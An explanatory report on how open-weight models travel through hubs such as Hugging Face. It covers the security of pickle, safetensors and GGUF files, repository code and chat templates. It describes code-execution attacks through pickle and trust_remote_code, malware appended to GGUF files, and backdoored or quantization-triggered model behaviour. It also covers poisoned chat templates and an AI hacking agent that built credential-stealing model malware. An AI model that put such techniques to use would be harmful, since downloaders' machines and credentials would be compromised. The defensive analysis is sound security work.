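# Model file formats and hosting hubs as chokepoints for AI safety controls

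## How an open model travels from its developer to a user

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights as files that anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well, and a large language model can have trillions of them. Companies such as Anthropic instead keep their models' weights on their own servers, and customers send requests to those servers. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model privately, alter it and pass it on, and the developer has no technical means of recalling the copies.

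Most of these files reach users through a hub, a website that hosts models for download. The largest is Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), reported that the platform had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies. Hugging Face (2026) had reported 13 million users and just over 2 million public models for 2025, so the number of models grew by roughly half in less than a year. The other main hubs are Google's Kaggle; ModelScope, which Alibaba set up in China; and the library of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer.

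This concentration makes hubs an obvious candidate for safety controls. A chokepoint is a place that most copies must pass through, so a single check there could reach most users. Whether a hub works as a chokepoint depends on what happens to the files before upload, during hosting and after download.

### What the developer uploads

After training, a model is in a computer's memory. Serialization writes it to a file, and loading rebuilds it in memory from that file. For years the usual format was pickle, Python's general way of saving objects. Pickle files contain instructions that run on loading, so they can carry malware. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends that developers instead use safetensors, a format that holds arrays of numbers and a short description of them, with nothing to run. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* shows how to upload the files to a personal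 or organization account with one command.

The result is a repository, one model's folder on the hub. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that takes up 1.56 terabytes, in July 2026 (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face lists 118 files in one user's copy. The weights fill 96 of them, most at about 17 gigabytes each. The file that describes the model's structure is 7 kilobytes, and the licence is 3 kilobytes.

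Repositories vary, but the files a user is likely to meet are these:

| File | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files (safetensors, or older pickle formats) | Hold the trained numbers as named arrays | Data |
| Index file | Lists which weight file holds which array | Data |
| `config.json` | Gives the model's structure, such as the number of layers | Settings |
| `generation_config.json` | Controls how the model picks its next word and when it stops | Settings |
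| Tokenizer files | Hold the vocabulary into which software splits text, and the special markers | Data and settings |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | Small script |
| Python files | Build an unusual model or prepare its inputs | Code |
| `README.md`, `LICENSE`, evaluation folder | Describe the model, its terms and its test scores | Documents |

Data, settings and code are harder to separate than the table suggests. As jifengwu2k (2026) points out in *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, the settings do not fully define the computation, and the names of the arrays are only conventions until a program interprets them. That program can come from software the user has already installed or from the repository itself. Kimi K3 uses code from its repository. Its page from Moonshot AI has the label "custom_code", and the loading instructions there switch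 on the option to trust the repository's code. A program can also take the place of the chat template. Kimi K3 came without a template, as a contributor noted in a proposal on the hub, *Add chat_template.jinja*, and kept its prompt format in a Python file. A reviewer would have to read code to learn what text the model receives.

The `README.md` file is also the model card. It describes the model for human readers and begins with a block of labels for the hub's software. The labels state the model's task, its licence, its training data and any model it derives from. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes how the hub uses these labels to sort search results and fill in the model's page. The uploader supplies most of this information, but anyone may propose a test score for any model, and the hub then displays that score with a "community" badge.

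### What the hub does with the files

Hugging Face stores each repository as a version-controlled folder built on Git, the system programmers use to track changes in software. Every change, or commit, gets a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, so altering a single byte produces a different hash. A commit hash always refers to the same set of files, but a branch name such as "main" refers to whatever the owner uploaded last, so a user who downloads "main" in March and again in May may receive different files.

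Each commit also triggers a scanner, a program that inspects files for signs of malicious content without loading the model. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a scan of every file in the repository, which can take a few minutes. If the scanner marks a file as unsafe, users see a warning. The scan does not assess the model's behaviour, so a model that readily explains how to make a weapon can pass.

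The owner can also gate the model, so that people can download the files only after accepting terms or receiving approval. Hugging Face recommends this for models with "dual-use concerns or commercial restrictions", but leaves the decision to the owner.

Every download is a request to the hub's servers, which makes the hub a potential control point. Its download figures count requests rather than users, so they are an imprecise measure of use. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts requests for one file, by default `config.json`, so that a model in 96 parts is not counted 96 times. Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads in six months for Alibaba's open-weight models, chiefly the Qwen family, but *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, warns that automated tests and bots download the same small models repeatedly. The counts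 can also understate use, since a company that downloads a model once and serves it to its whole workforce counts once, and cloud providers keep their own copies. *The ATOM Report* nevertheless found that the other available usage data follow the same trends as Hugging Face's counts. These copies matter more than the bots for judging a chokepoint, because one request may be the hub's only chance to influence a deployment with thousands of users.

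### Conversions and copies

Many people use a derivative model and never download the developer's own files. A derivative is made from another model by further training, editing, merging or quantization. Hugging Face sorts derivatives into four types. A fine-tune is the original after extra training, and an adapter is a small set of weights that the user applies on top of the original. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. A quantized version stores the same weights at lower precision, which makes the model smaller and lets it run on weaker hardware.

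Quantization shrinks Kimi K3 to 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common precision for publishing weights, the files would take up 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot AI prepared the model for quantization during training, but outsiders often quantize models after release. For personal computers, they commonly use GGUF, a format that packs weights, settings and a chat template into a single file.

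Hugging Face held 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with 180 to 210 new repositories a day, according to its August 2026 report on open models, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the hub's figure, though the two counts may use different definitions. The third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, behind Alibaba and Google, was Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train builds of other developers' models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, found that 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models made by continued pretraining (more training of the original, general kind) and 4% to quantized models. About 7% went to models derived from other derivatives.

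Each round gives the files a new publisher and new hashes. If the original developer signs a release, the signature proves cryptographically that the holder of a certain key vouched for files with certain hashes. It does not cover a quantized copy, which has different hashes even though it may behave almost exactly like the original. A derivative may also lose abilities its parent had. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) deals with quantized copies on public hubs that do not work at all. Other derivatives work as their makers intend but have been altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. These are called uncensored models, and uploaders often tag them "abliterated".

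Tracing a copy to its source is therefore harder than it looks on a model's page. The hub can work out the type of relation between a model and its parent, but it takes the parent's name from a field in the model card. If neither the uploader nor their tools fill in that field, the model has no visible ancestry. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares model hubs to the registries where programmers get software packages, and cites earlier work that found dependencies between models "often implicit and poorly tracked".

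Some copies are unaltered. A commit on Hugging Face titled *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6* reproduces a Moonshot AI repository under another account, including its licence, chat template, Python code and eight files of benchmark scores. The new owner controls that copy. If Moonshot AI later corrected a score or fixed a fault in the code, the duplicate would stay the same until its owner updated it.

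### What happens on the user's machine

Many users load models with Transformers, a Python library that Hugging Face maintains. A single call loads a model's settings, vocabulary and weights, first downloading and storing any that are not already on the machine, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The library reads `config.json` to choose the right kind of model, builds it with random weights, then replaces those with the trained weights from the files. Two details in Hugging Face's *Loading models* matter for security. The library picks safetensors files over pickle files where the repository has both, and it loads a custom model only if the user sets an option to trust remote code. Users who do so can name a commit hash, which prevents the code from changing between loads.

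The local store works the same way. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes a layout that names each file by its hash. Several other programs share this layout, including llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF models. The hashes make it easy to tell whether two files are identical, but they do not show who made a file, because each hash comes from the same hub that served the file. Once the files are in the store, the model can run without contacting the hub again.

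Loading a model uses neither the licence nor the evaluation folder, and users often don't have them. Hugging Face notes that most people who want a GGUF model download one file from the repository, which leaves the separate licence, model card and test scores on the hub.

### Three purposes of control, and four questions

Safety controls on this route serve three purposes. Malware defence protects the person who downloads a model from harmful code in the files. Restrictions on use, such as licences, gated downloads and the removal of models, are meant to protect everyone else from what that person might do. Evidence of evaluation lets a user, customer or regulator confirm that somebody tested a particular model and see the results. This evidence can be an attestation, which is a signed statement about a specific file, and it often depends on provenance, a record of where the model came from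 and how its makers built it.

These controls differ in who might try to defeat them. A user who wants to avoid malware has good reason to keep the scanner on and heed its warnings, while one who wants help with a crime has good reason to remove any restriction and owns the computer it would have to run on. Cheating on test results is mostly a temptation for uploaders, who gain from a good score. The same technique can therefore work well for one purpose and be nearly useless for another.

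The first question to ask about any control is who applies it. The developer, the hub, whoever converts the files or the user could do so, and each has access to a different part of the route. A hub can scan every file uploaded to it, but not a file that one user hands to another on a disk.

It also matters whether a check stays with the files when they are copied. A gate is part of a page on the hub, so the files have no gate once someone has downloaded them. The duplicate of Kimi K2.6 kept the original's benchmark scores because they were stored as files in the same folder, but the new owner could edit them.

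The user's software may not act on a warning about an unsafe file, because the warning appears on a web page that a program fetching the model by name does not need to open. The option to trust remote code is more effective here, since the library refuses to load a custom model unless that option is set.

The last question is how much money, skill and time it takes to avoid the control. This depends on users' habits as well as on technology. Moonshot AI's instructions for Kimi K3 include the option to trust its code, and people who have copied that line for a reputable developer may well copy it for an unknown one. Once an approved user uploads a gated model's files again without a gate, everyone else can find them by searching, with almost no effort.

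## Pickle files and repository code that run when a model is loaded

Loading a model can run code that came with it, either instructions in a pickle file or Python files in the repository. Honest developers use both every day, so a hub or library can't treat them as signs of malware. The main defences are in the software on the user's machine.

### How a pickle file rebuilds an object

A Python program keeps its data in objects, which can be as small as a date or as large as a neural network. Pickle saves an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. To load the file, Python's pickle module follows the instructions in order and keeps its unfinished work on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items only at the top.

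The fraction three quarters makes a harmless example. A recent version of Python saves it as roughly the following steps, leaving out some bookkeeping:

| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find `Fraction` in Python's `fractions` module and add it to the stack | `Fraction` |
| 2 | Add the number 3 | `Fraction`, 3 |
| 3 | Add the number 4 | `Fraction`, 3, 4 |
| 4 | Bundle the top two items together | `Fraction`, (3, 4) |
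| 5 | Remove the bundle and `Fraction`, call `Fraction` with 3 and 4, and add the result | the fraction 3/4 |
| 6 | Stop and hand the top item to the user's program | empty |

Step 5 makes pickle flexible. The pickle module doesn't need built-in support for fractions, only the name of a class or function that can make one and the values to pass to it. Anyone who writes a new kind of object can specify which function rebuilds it, and pickle will record that function's name in the file. PyTorch, the Python library that most model developers use, saves arrays of weights this way. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the library's usual file as a ZIP archive with one pickle file for the structure and separate files for the numbers. The part that can run is therefore small, even in a model of many gigabytes.

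The same step lets a file run a program. Pickle does not restrict which functions can rebuild objects, so steps 1 and 5 work with any function that Python can find on the machine. One of those functions passes a command to the operating system. If a file names that function instead of `Fraction` and supplies a command instead of two numbers, Python runs the command while loading the file. The user cannot inspect the object first because it does not exist until the instructions have run.

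*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts pickle's sensitive instructions into those that import something by name, those that call it and those that alter an existing object. Alteration looks the most innocent because it includes adding an item to a list, but a file can also use it to change objects in the running Python program that are unrelated to the model. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes in its threat model a file that delays the harm by replacing one of the model's own functions, so that the attacker's code runs only when the user first uses the model.

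Kellas and colleagues report that security researchers have publicised these dangers since 2011 and that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. The programs inside these models have stolen passwords and access keys, collected details of the victim's system, and opened connections that let an attacker control the machine remotely.

### Loading only the weights

Loading a plain set of weights requires very little of what pickle can do. PyTorch recommends that developers save a "state dict", a table that pairs the name of each array with its numbers, and a loader can rebuild one with a handful of functions. PyTorch's weights-only mode therefore replaces Python's pickle reader with a restricted one that imports nothing during loading and calls only functions on an allowlist that PyTorch's developers have approved. The allowlist includes PyTorch's functions for rebuilding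 arrays and two simple containers from Python's standard library, according to comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*. `Fraction` is not on the list, so the harmless file in the example would fail to load.

PyTorch introduced the mode as an option in late 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 with a warning that the change would break some existing code (PyTorch, 2025). In *BC-Breaking Change*, the forum post announcing the switch, mikaylagawarecki cited a recent attack in which an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, had sabotaged large training runs, partly by planting code in saved models.

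Some legitimate files now fail to load. If a developer saved the whole model as one Python object instead of a state dict, the new default rejects it, and the forum post advises users to switch the protection off. Custom array types and arrays from NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, fail until the user adds the functions needed to load them to the allowlist. The error message explains both remedies, warning that loading the file with the protection off "will likely succeed" but can let the file run any code, and that users should do so only if they trust the source.

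Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one file needed a function outside PyTorch's allowlist. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 functions were missing from the allowlist, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers, so most of the conflicts came from ordinary software that PyTorch's developers had not listed.

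The user may never see the error message, because a library can switch off weights-only loading itself. The maintainers of Flair, a text-analysis library, did this in their own loading command because Flair needs functions that the allowlist omits. Someone who loads a Flair model therefore gets the old, unrestricted behaviour without having chosen it, whatever PyTorch's default is. PyTorch has a setting that forces weights-only loading on every call, including calls that ask for the opposite. A company could apply it to all its machines, but it would no longer be able to load models like Flair's.

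Weights-only loading has also had flaws. The vulnerability database entry *PYSEC-2025-41* (OSV, 2025) describes one that let a malicious file run commands despite the protection in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. PyTorch fixed it in 2.6, the same release that made the mode the default, so people who had chosen the safer mode early were exposed until they upgraded. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a second flaw, in versions before 2.10, that let a crafted file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. An allowlist limits which functions a file can call, but the approved functions still process numbers the attacker supplies, and a bug in one of them can be enough for an attack to succeed. PyTorch's documentation warns that memory corruption may still be possible, and that the mode does not stop a file from crashing or stalling the program that loads it.

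Even so, the change of default probably protected ordinary users more than any warning on a web page could. It reached everyone who upgraded PyTorch, including people who load files from other hubs or from a disk, and someone has to deliberately override it, though that may be a library maintainer rather than the user.

### PickleBall: a separate policy for each library

A single allowlist for every model is bound to be too narrow for some. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, generates a separate allowlist for each library. A Flair model, for example, should need only what Flair's own code uses to build such a model, which PickleBall can identify by analyzing that code.

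PickleBall has to rely on the library because developers rarely publish the program that trained and saved a particular model. It starts from the library's definition of the model and keeps a queue of object types to examine. For each type, it checks whether the library specifies a special function for rebuilding it. If so, PickleBall adds that function to the policy and the types of its arguments to the queue. Otherwise, it adds the type itself to the policy, then queues the type's variants and the types of everything stored inside it. The process ends when the queue is empty. It took 14 seconds for the median library and has to be repeated only when the library changes.

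A PickleBall policy has one list of everything a file may refer to by name and a much shorter list of what it may call as a function. For Flair, the policy allowed 1,186 names but only 62 function calls. The Flair models in the test used 34 names and 6 calls, so the policy was much looser than they needed.

When someone loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the policy. If a file refers to something the policy does not allow, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and continues loading. It stops with an error only if the model tries to use the placeholder. This helps because many files contain leftovers from training that are not needed to run the model, such as the settings of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusted the weights). Twelve Flair models loaded successfully for this reason, even though the policy had missed some of their contents.

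The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign files, which were popular models from 16 libraries, and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious files, 82 came from earlier research on malware found on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to get past scanners. PickleBall stopped every malicious file under every library's policy. It loaded 201 of the benign models, or 79.8%, and each gave the same output on a test task as under ordinary loading. PyTorch's weights-only mode also stopped all the malicious files, but loaded only 157 of the benign ones.

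| Library | Benign models | Loaded by weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The failures are concentrated in a few libraries, so the overall rates depend heavily on the mix of models in the sample. YOLOv11, a popular family of models for recognising objects in images, accounts for a fifth of the benign files and 36 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Most of the YOLO failures occurred because the files refer to the same component by inconsistent names, and PickleBall recognised only one of them. The MeloTTS models loaded properly but then tried to open another pickle file while running, which PickleBall blocked.

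PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious samples, but earlier scanners had already caught 82 of them, and none was written to defeat an allowlist. Almost any sensible allowlist would block a file that imports the operating system's command function, since no model needs it, and PyTorch's much simpler list did equally well. PickleBall's main contribution is loading 44 more benign models than PyTorch's list. This matters because every model that fails to load gives people a reason to switch the protection off, as Flair's maintainers did.

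A file can still call the functions PickleBall permits in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments, and the combination might do harm even if each function is harmless by itself. Attackers have long used this technique against other software, assembling attacks from code already on the machine. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or on weights-only loading, but they did not rule one out. They treated tampering with the weights, malicious code elsewhere in the repository, and changes to the library that PickleBall trusts as out of scope.

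Some practical obstacles remain. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis would work, and users must know which library a model belongs to before loading it. The simplest arrangement would be for library maintainers to publish a policy with each release, as the researchers suggest. Speed should not be an obstacle, since the median load took only 1.75% longer.

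### How common pickle still is

The value of these defences depends on how many people still load pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face contained pickle models in March 2025. Their sample was all 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, whatever their age. A later survey by Qin and colleagues found a share of only 9.3% (929 of 10,023), using almost the same popularity threshold but including only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

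These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the use of pickle collapsed within about a year. The older sample includes models that people uploaded years ago and still download, and the newer one leaves them out. A repository from 2021 that contains only pickle files counted in March 2025 but could not appear in the second survey, even though it poses the same risk today if it is still popular.

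The two teams also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions, which are unreliable because files with the same extension may or may not contain pickle. Qin and colleagues also started with extensions, which gave them 10,125 suspect files. They accepted 8,859 of these as pickle because Hugging Face's scanner had returned a result for them. They checked most of the others by trying to load them or by looking inside, which confirmed 685 more and excluded 580. Kellas and colleagues' figure might have been somewhat lower if they had made similar checks.

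Even so, differences in method alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Developers of recent popular models seem to favour other formats, and Kellas and colleagues noted that the best-known language models now come as safetensors. But the figures can't show how fast pickle is disappearing from the models people download.

Neither percentage is the share of users who run pickle instructions, because many repositories offer the same weights in pickle and safetensors, and the Transformers library loads safetensors when both are available. In March 2025, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, while those with only pickle had more than 400 million. The second number is a better guide to exposure, though it leaves out anyone who uses other software to load the pickle copy from a repository with both formats.

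Pickle files also reappear when people modify models. Kellas and colleagues found derivatives of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose makers had added a pickle file with the settings used for further training. The file isn't needed to run the model, but a program that opens it will run the instructions inside. Well-known developers upload pickle files too. The most popular one in the newer survey came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

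### Python code in the repository

Even if every pickle file were converted to safetensors, attackers could still put malicious code in the Python files that some repositories include for unusual models. A field in `config.json` specifies which of these files Transformers should use. If the user enables the `trust_remote_code` option, the library downloads the files and runs them with the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts. It does this before reading any weights, so neither the weight format nor PyTorch's weights-only mode prevents it.

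A case from November 2026 shows how an attacker can use this. The security company JFrog described it in the post *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) covers the findings in detail. On 24 November, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, but the repository held a credential-stealing program that would run if someone loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` switched on. The uploader had also put the program in two pickle files and tried a third route through the chat template.

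The program ran on the machine that had made it fourteen seconds after the upload, apparently as a test. It collected that machine's secrets and posted them to a Hugging Face repository that JFrog's researchers could read. The researchers concluded with high confidence that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The leaked material included the agent's API key, database password and task list. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

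About five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A scanner that looks for dangerous pickle instructions had nothing to examine, because the attack relied on the repository's Python code. The code targeted servers that run models for many users, where it could find passwords for databases and other services. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

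Defences on the user's machine gave uneven protection against these repositories. According to ThreatRoundup, weights-only loading blocks the pickle files, and Transformers blocks the attempt through the chat template, although some other programs do not. A user's only protection against the Python files was to leave `trust_remote_code` off. The repositories contained no model weights, but by the time a user noticed, the program would already have run.

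The attacker also sent the stolen data to Hugging Face. A company can easily block an unfamiliar address, but a server that loads models from Hugging Face needs access to the site. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

### Who decides, and whether a hub could forbid such code

At present the person who loads a model decides whether its repository code runs, usually with a single setting. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off has no drawback when the model uses a standard design. When it doesn't, the user has to trust the code or give up the model, and few people can read several files of Python and judge whether they are safe. Naming a particular commit does not help if the code was malicious from the start.

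Other tools have moved towards asking users before running code. PyTorch's command for fetching models from online code repositories used to run code from unfamiliar repositories after showing only a warning. The release notes for version 2.11.0, *pypi torch 2.11.0*, describe a new default that requires the user to confirm before such code runs. This prevents accidents, but a person who has already decided to try the model will probably agree.

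An option to block repository code does not protect users if a bug lets code bypass it. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. In June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) had also described a flaw that let malicious models run code. A rule enforced by the hub would not depend on every user having a corrected version of the library.

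Hugging Face could make such a rule because it receives every file at upload. It could reject Python files, or accept them only from accounts it has checked. It also maintains Transformers and could remove the option there. Its library for datasets, the collections of examples used to train and test models, is a partial precedent. That library once ran Python scripts that came with a dataset, and Hugging Face gradually restricted this, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*. Datasets could still be dangerous after that, and in July 2026 an intruder got into the company's systems through a malicious dataset that its servers processed, as the security company Elastic recounts.

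A complete ban on repository code would burden developers of unusual models. Kimi K3 depends on code in its repository, so under a ban, users could not have loaded it with the usual Transformers call until someone added its architecture to the library. Because that takes time, a developer who wanted people to try a new model on release day would probably publish the code elsewhere and tell users to install it from there. Users would then be trusting the same code, but the hub could not inspect or remove it.

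Limiting code to checked accounts would be less disruptive. Moonshot AI could have released Kimi K3 as it did, while the account in JFrog's case, which was new when it published its first model, would have had to pass a check before uploading any code. An attacker could still take over a trusted account, and Hugging Face would have to set rules for who qualifies, which might shut out students and small research groups that publish new designs. But the decision would rest with the company that can see an account's history, and most users would not have to judge a stranger's code themselves.

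## Safetensors and GGUF, the formats meant to hold only data

Safetensors and GGUF are the main alternatives to pickle. Safetensors comes close to holding only data. GGUF also holds settings and a chat template, and attackers have begun to use the template against people who download models.

### The safetensors layout

A safetensors file contains the length of its header, then the header, then the weights. The header is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, so a person can read it.

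| Part | What it holds | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | One whole number, stored in 8 bytes | At most 100 million |
| Array descriptions, in the header | Each array's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions | The size must match the type and shape |
| Free-text metadata, in the header | Optional pairs of labels and values | Text only |
| Numbers | The arrays, one after another | Must fill the rest of the file exactly |

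Suppose a model has a single array, named "weights", with two rows and three columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the array takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The header gives the type as F32, the shape as 2 by 3 and the position as bytes 0 to 24 of the data. Without spaces, this header is 63 characters long. The library adds a space to bring it to 64, a multiple of eight, and the complete file is 8 + 64 + 24 = 96 bytes.

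The loader checks this arithmetic before it returns any numbers. In the source code, Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, it first rejects any header that is too long. It then sorts the arrays by position and checks that the first starts at byte 0 and each later one starts exactly where the previous one ends, which prevents gaps and overlaps. For each array, it calculates the size from the shape and number type and compares this with the space the header assigns. If the header in the example gave the shape as 2 by 4, the array would need 32 bytes but have only 24, and loading would fail. Finally, the loader compares the total with the file's actual size, so it would reject the 96-byte file if it had one extra byte at the end.

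The numbers in these files can be anything, so an attacker could disguise a program as an array or spread it across real weights. EvilModel, a 2021 paper, demonstrated the second method by hiding malware in the weights' least significant bits. Loading the file does not run the hidden program, because something else has to extract it and run it.

The layout also has no place for the model's structure, so an unusual model in safetensors can still come with malicious Python code.

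### Audit, adoption and a new home

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. The following year, with the research group EleutherAI and the image-model company Stability AI, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the library. The auditors found no flaw that would let a file run code, but they found imprecise wording in the specification and missing checks that allowed polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. Polyglots matter to a hub because a scanner might treat a file as one format while the user's program opens it as the other. Hugging Face fixed both the wording and the checks. The audit covered the 2023 version of the library, so it is weaker evidence about later versions and about other programs that read the same files.

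Automation drove much of the early adoption of safetensors. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, narrowed the 996,939 model repositories that Hugging Face listed in August 2024 to 1,032 that predated the format's release, had changed during 2024 and contained a saved model. They examined the 4,889 commits that touched model files and identified each file's format from its contents instead of its extension. Use of safetensors grew, but many of the new files came from a Hugging Face tool that converts PyTorch models and proposes adding the result to the repository.

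Most owners ignored these proposals. This is weak evidence that they opposed converting their models, because anyone can request a conversion of any public model, and many owners may never have asked for one. The sample also includes only older projects that were still maintained, so it leaves out abandoned repositories, whose owners are the least likely to replace a pickle file.

By April 2026, safetensors was the default format for sharing models on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Hugging Face reports that "tens of thousands of models" use it, which must be a loose minimum because the hub has more than 2 million models. The survey by Qin and colleagues indirectly supports safetensors being the default, because few of the newer popular repositories contained pickle files, but some of those without pickle files will have used GGUF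 or another format.

The same post announced that safetensors had moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation now controls the project's trademark, code repository and governance, while two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work. Existing files and programs were unaffected. The maintainers are also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may use safetensors to save models. That could improve security more than the change of ownership, because developers who used PyTorch's default way of saving a model would then produce a file that contains no code to run.

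Because of the move, Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face will not give it control of the format. If the two companies wanted every safetensors file to carry a licence field, they would have to persuade the project's other members, though they could still require the field for uploads to their own hub.

### The GGUF layout

GGUF files follow a similar order but hold more. The documentation that Mintlify hosts for GGML, the library underneath llama.cpp, gives these parts:

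| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Opening | The letters "GGUF", the format version (now 3), and the numbers of arrays and metadata entries |
| Metadata table | Named settings, such as the model's architecture, vocabulary and chat template |
| List of arrays | Each array's name, shape, number type and starting position |
| Padding | Filler up to the next multiple of 32 bytes, unless the metadata sets a different interval |
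| Weights | The numbers, usually at low precision |

In GGUF, each array has to start at a multiple of the padding interval. The 2-by-3 array from the earlier example would still take 24 bytes, but a second array could not start until byte 32, leaving 8 bytes of filler, which Safetensors does not allow.

A bigger difference is how loaders treat extra data at the end of the file. The list of arrays is enough to calculate where the weights end, but llama.cpp and LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, ignore anything after that point. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that an attacker can append a whole program to the file without changing how the model loads or behaves. A GGUF reader could prevent this by comparing the expected file size with the actual one, as the safetensors loader does.

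The safetensors library stores free-text metadata without interpreting it, whereas a GGUF reader needs the file's metadata to run the model. For example, the architecture entry determines which calculations to perform, and the padding entry affects where the reader looks for the weights.

GGUF includes a chat template because a single file is supposed to be enough to hold a conversation. The template turns a chat program's list of messages into the continuous text a language model reads, with special markers showing where each speaker starts and stops. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* compares the markers for Google's Gemma 4 with those for LFM2, another model family, which have little in common. A model that receives the wrong markers may answer badly or not at all. Templates also describe the tools a model can use and handle its reasoning, images and sound. This requires conditions and loops,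 so most developers write templates in Jinja2, a small programming language.

A GGUF file therefore contains a program that runs before every reply. llama.cpp restricts this program so that it cannot reach the operating system, but it can change the text the model receives in any way.

Safetensors repositories also have templates, and an attacker can tamper with them in the same way. They are in a separate file, usually `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`. A reviewer can open that small text file and see what changed between versions, whereas a GGUF template is inside a file of several gigabytes. GGUF is also the normal way to share quantized models. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026, and put the format's share of quantized models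 there at 89.5%.

### Parser bugs and learned behaviour

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes safetensors as providing "guarantees of no remote code execution". The format removes the need to run code from the file, but users still depend on the program that reads it, which can have bugs.

GGUF readers have had several security bugs. *GGUF Python Reader* describes a Python tool that lacked the main C++ reader's size limits, so a 44-byte file could make it run endlessly. According to professor-moody's *GGUF Format*, Cisco's security researchers found memory errors in llama.cpp's handling of GGUF files, and such errors can sometimes let an attacker run code. Until May 2024, llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, ran templates from GGUF files without restrictions, so a malicious template could run code on the user's machine. These are ordinary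 software bugs that users can fix by updating. Safetensors readers are less prone to such bugs because the format has a short header and few rules.

No format can check what a model has learned. If a model writes insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, its weights are still valid numbers. Researchers have produced such hidden behaviour by tampering with training data, by training a finished model further, and by editing weights directly.

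Attackers can also exploit quantization. Researchers have trained models that seem harmless at full precision but become malicious when someone converts them with the standard GGUF methods. The person converting the model could be honest, and safety tests on the original would not reveal the problem. Anyone relying on a test result needs to know which precision the testers used.

### Poisoned chat templates

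Tampering with a template is much easier than training a malicious model. The company Pillar Security publicised the danger in July 2025. Its *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* describes a malicious GGUF file on Hugging Face that had passed the hub's security scans, which checked for other kinds of threat. Fogel and Cohen of Pillar then measured the attack with colleagues at Fujitsu's research arm.

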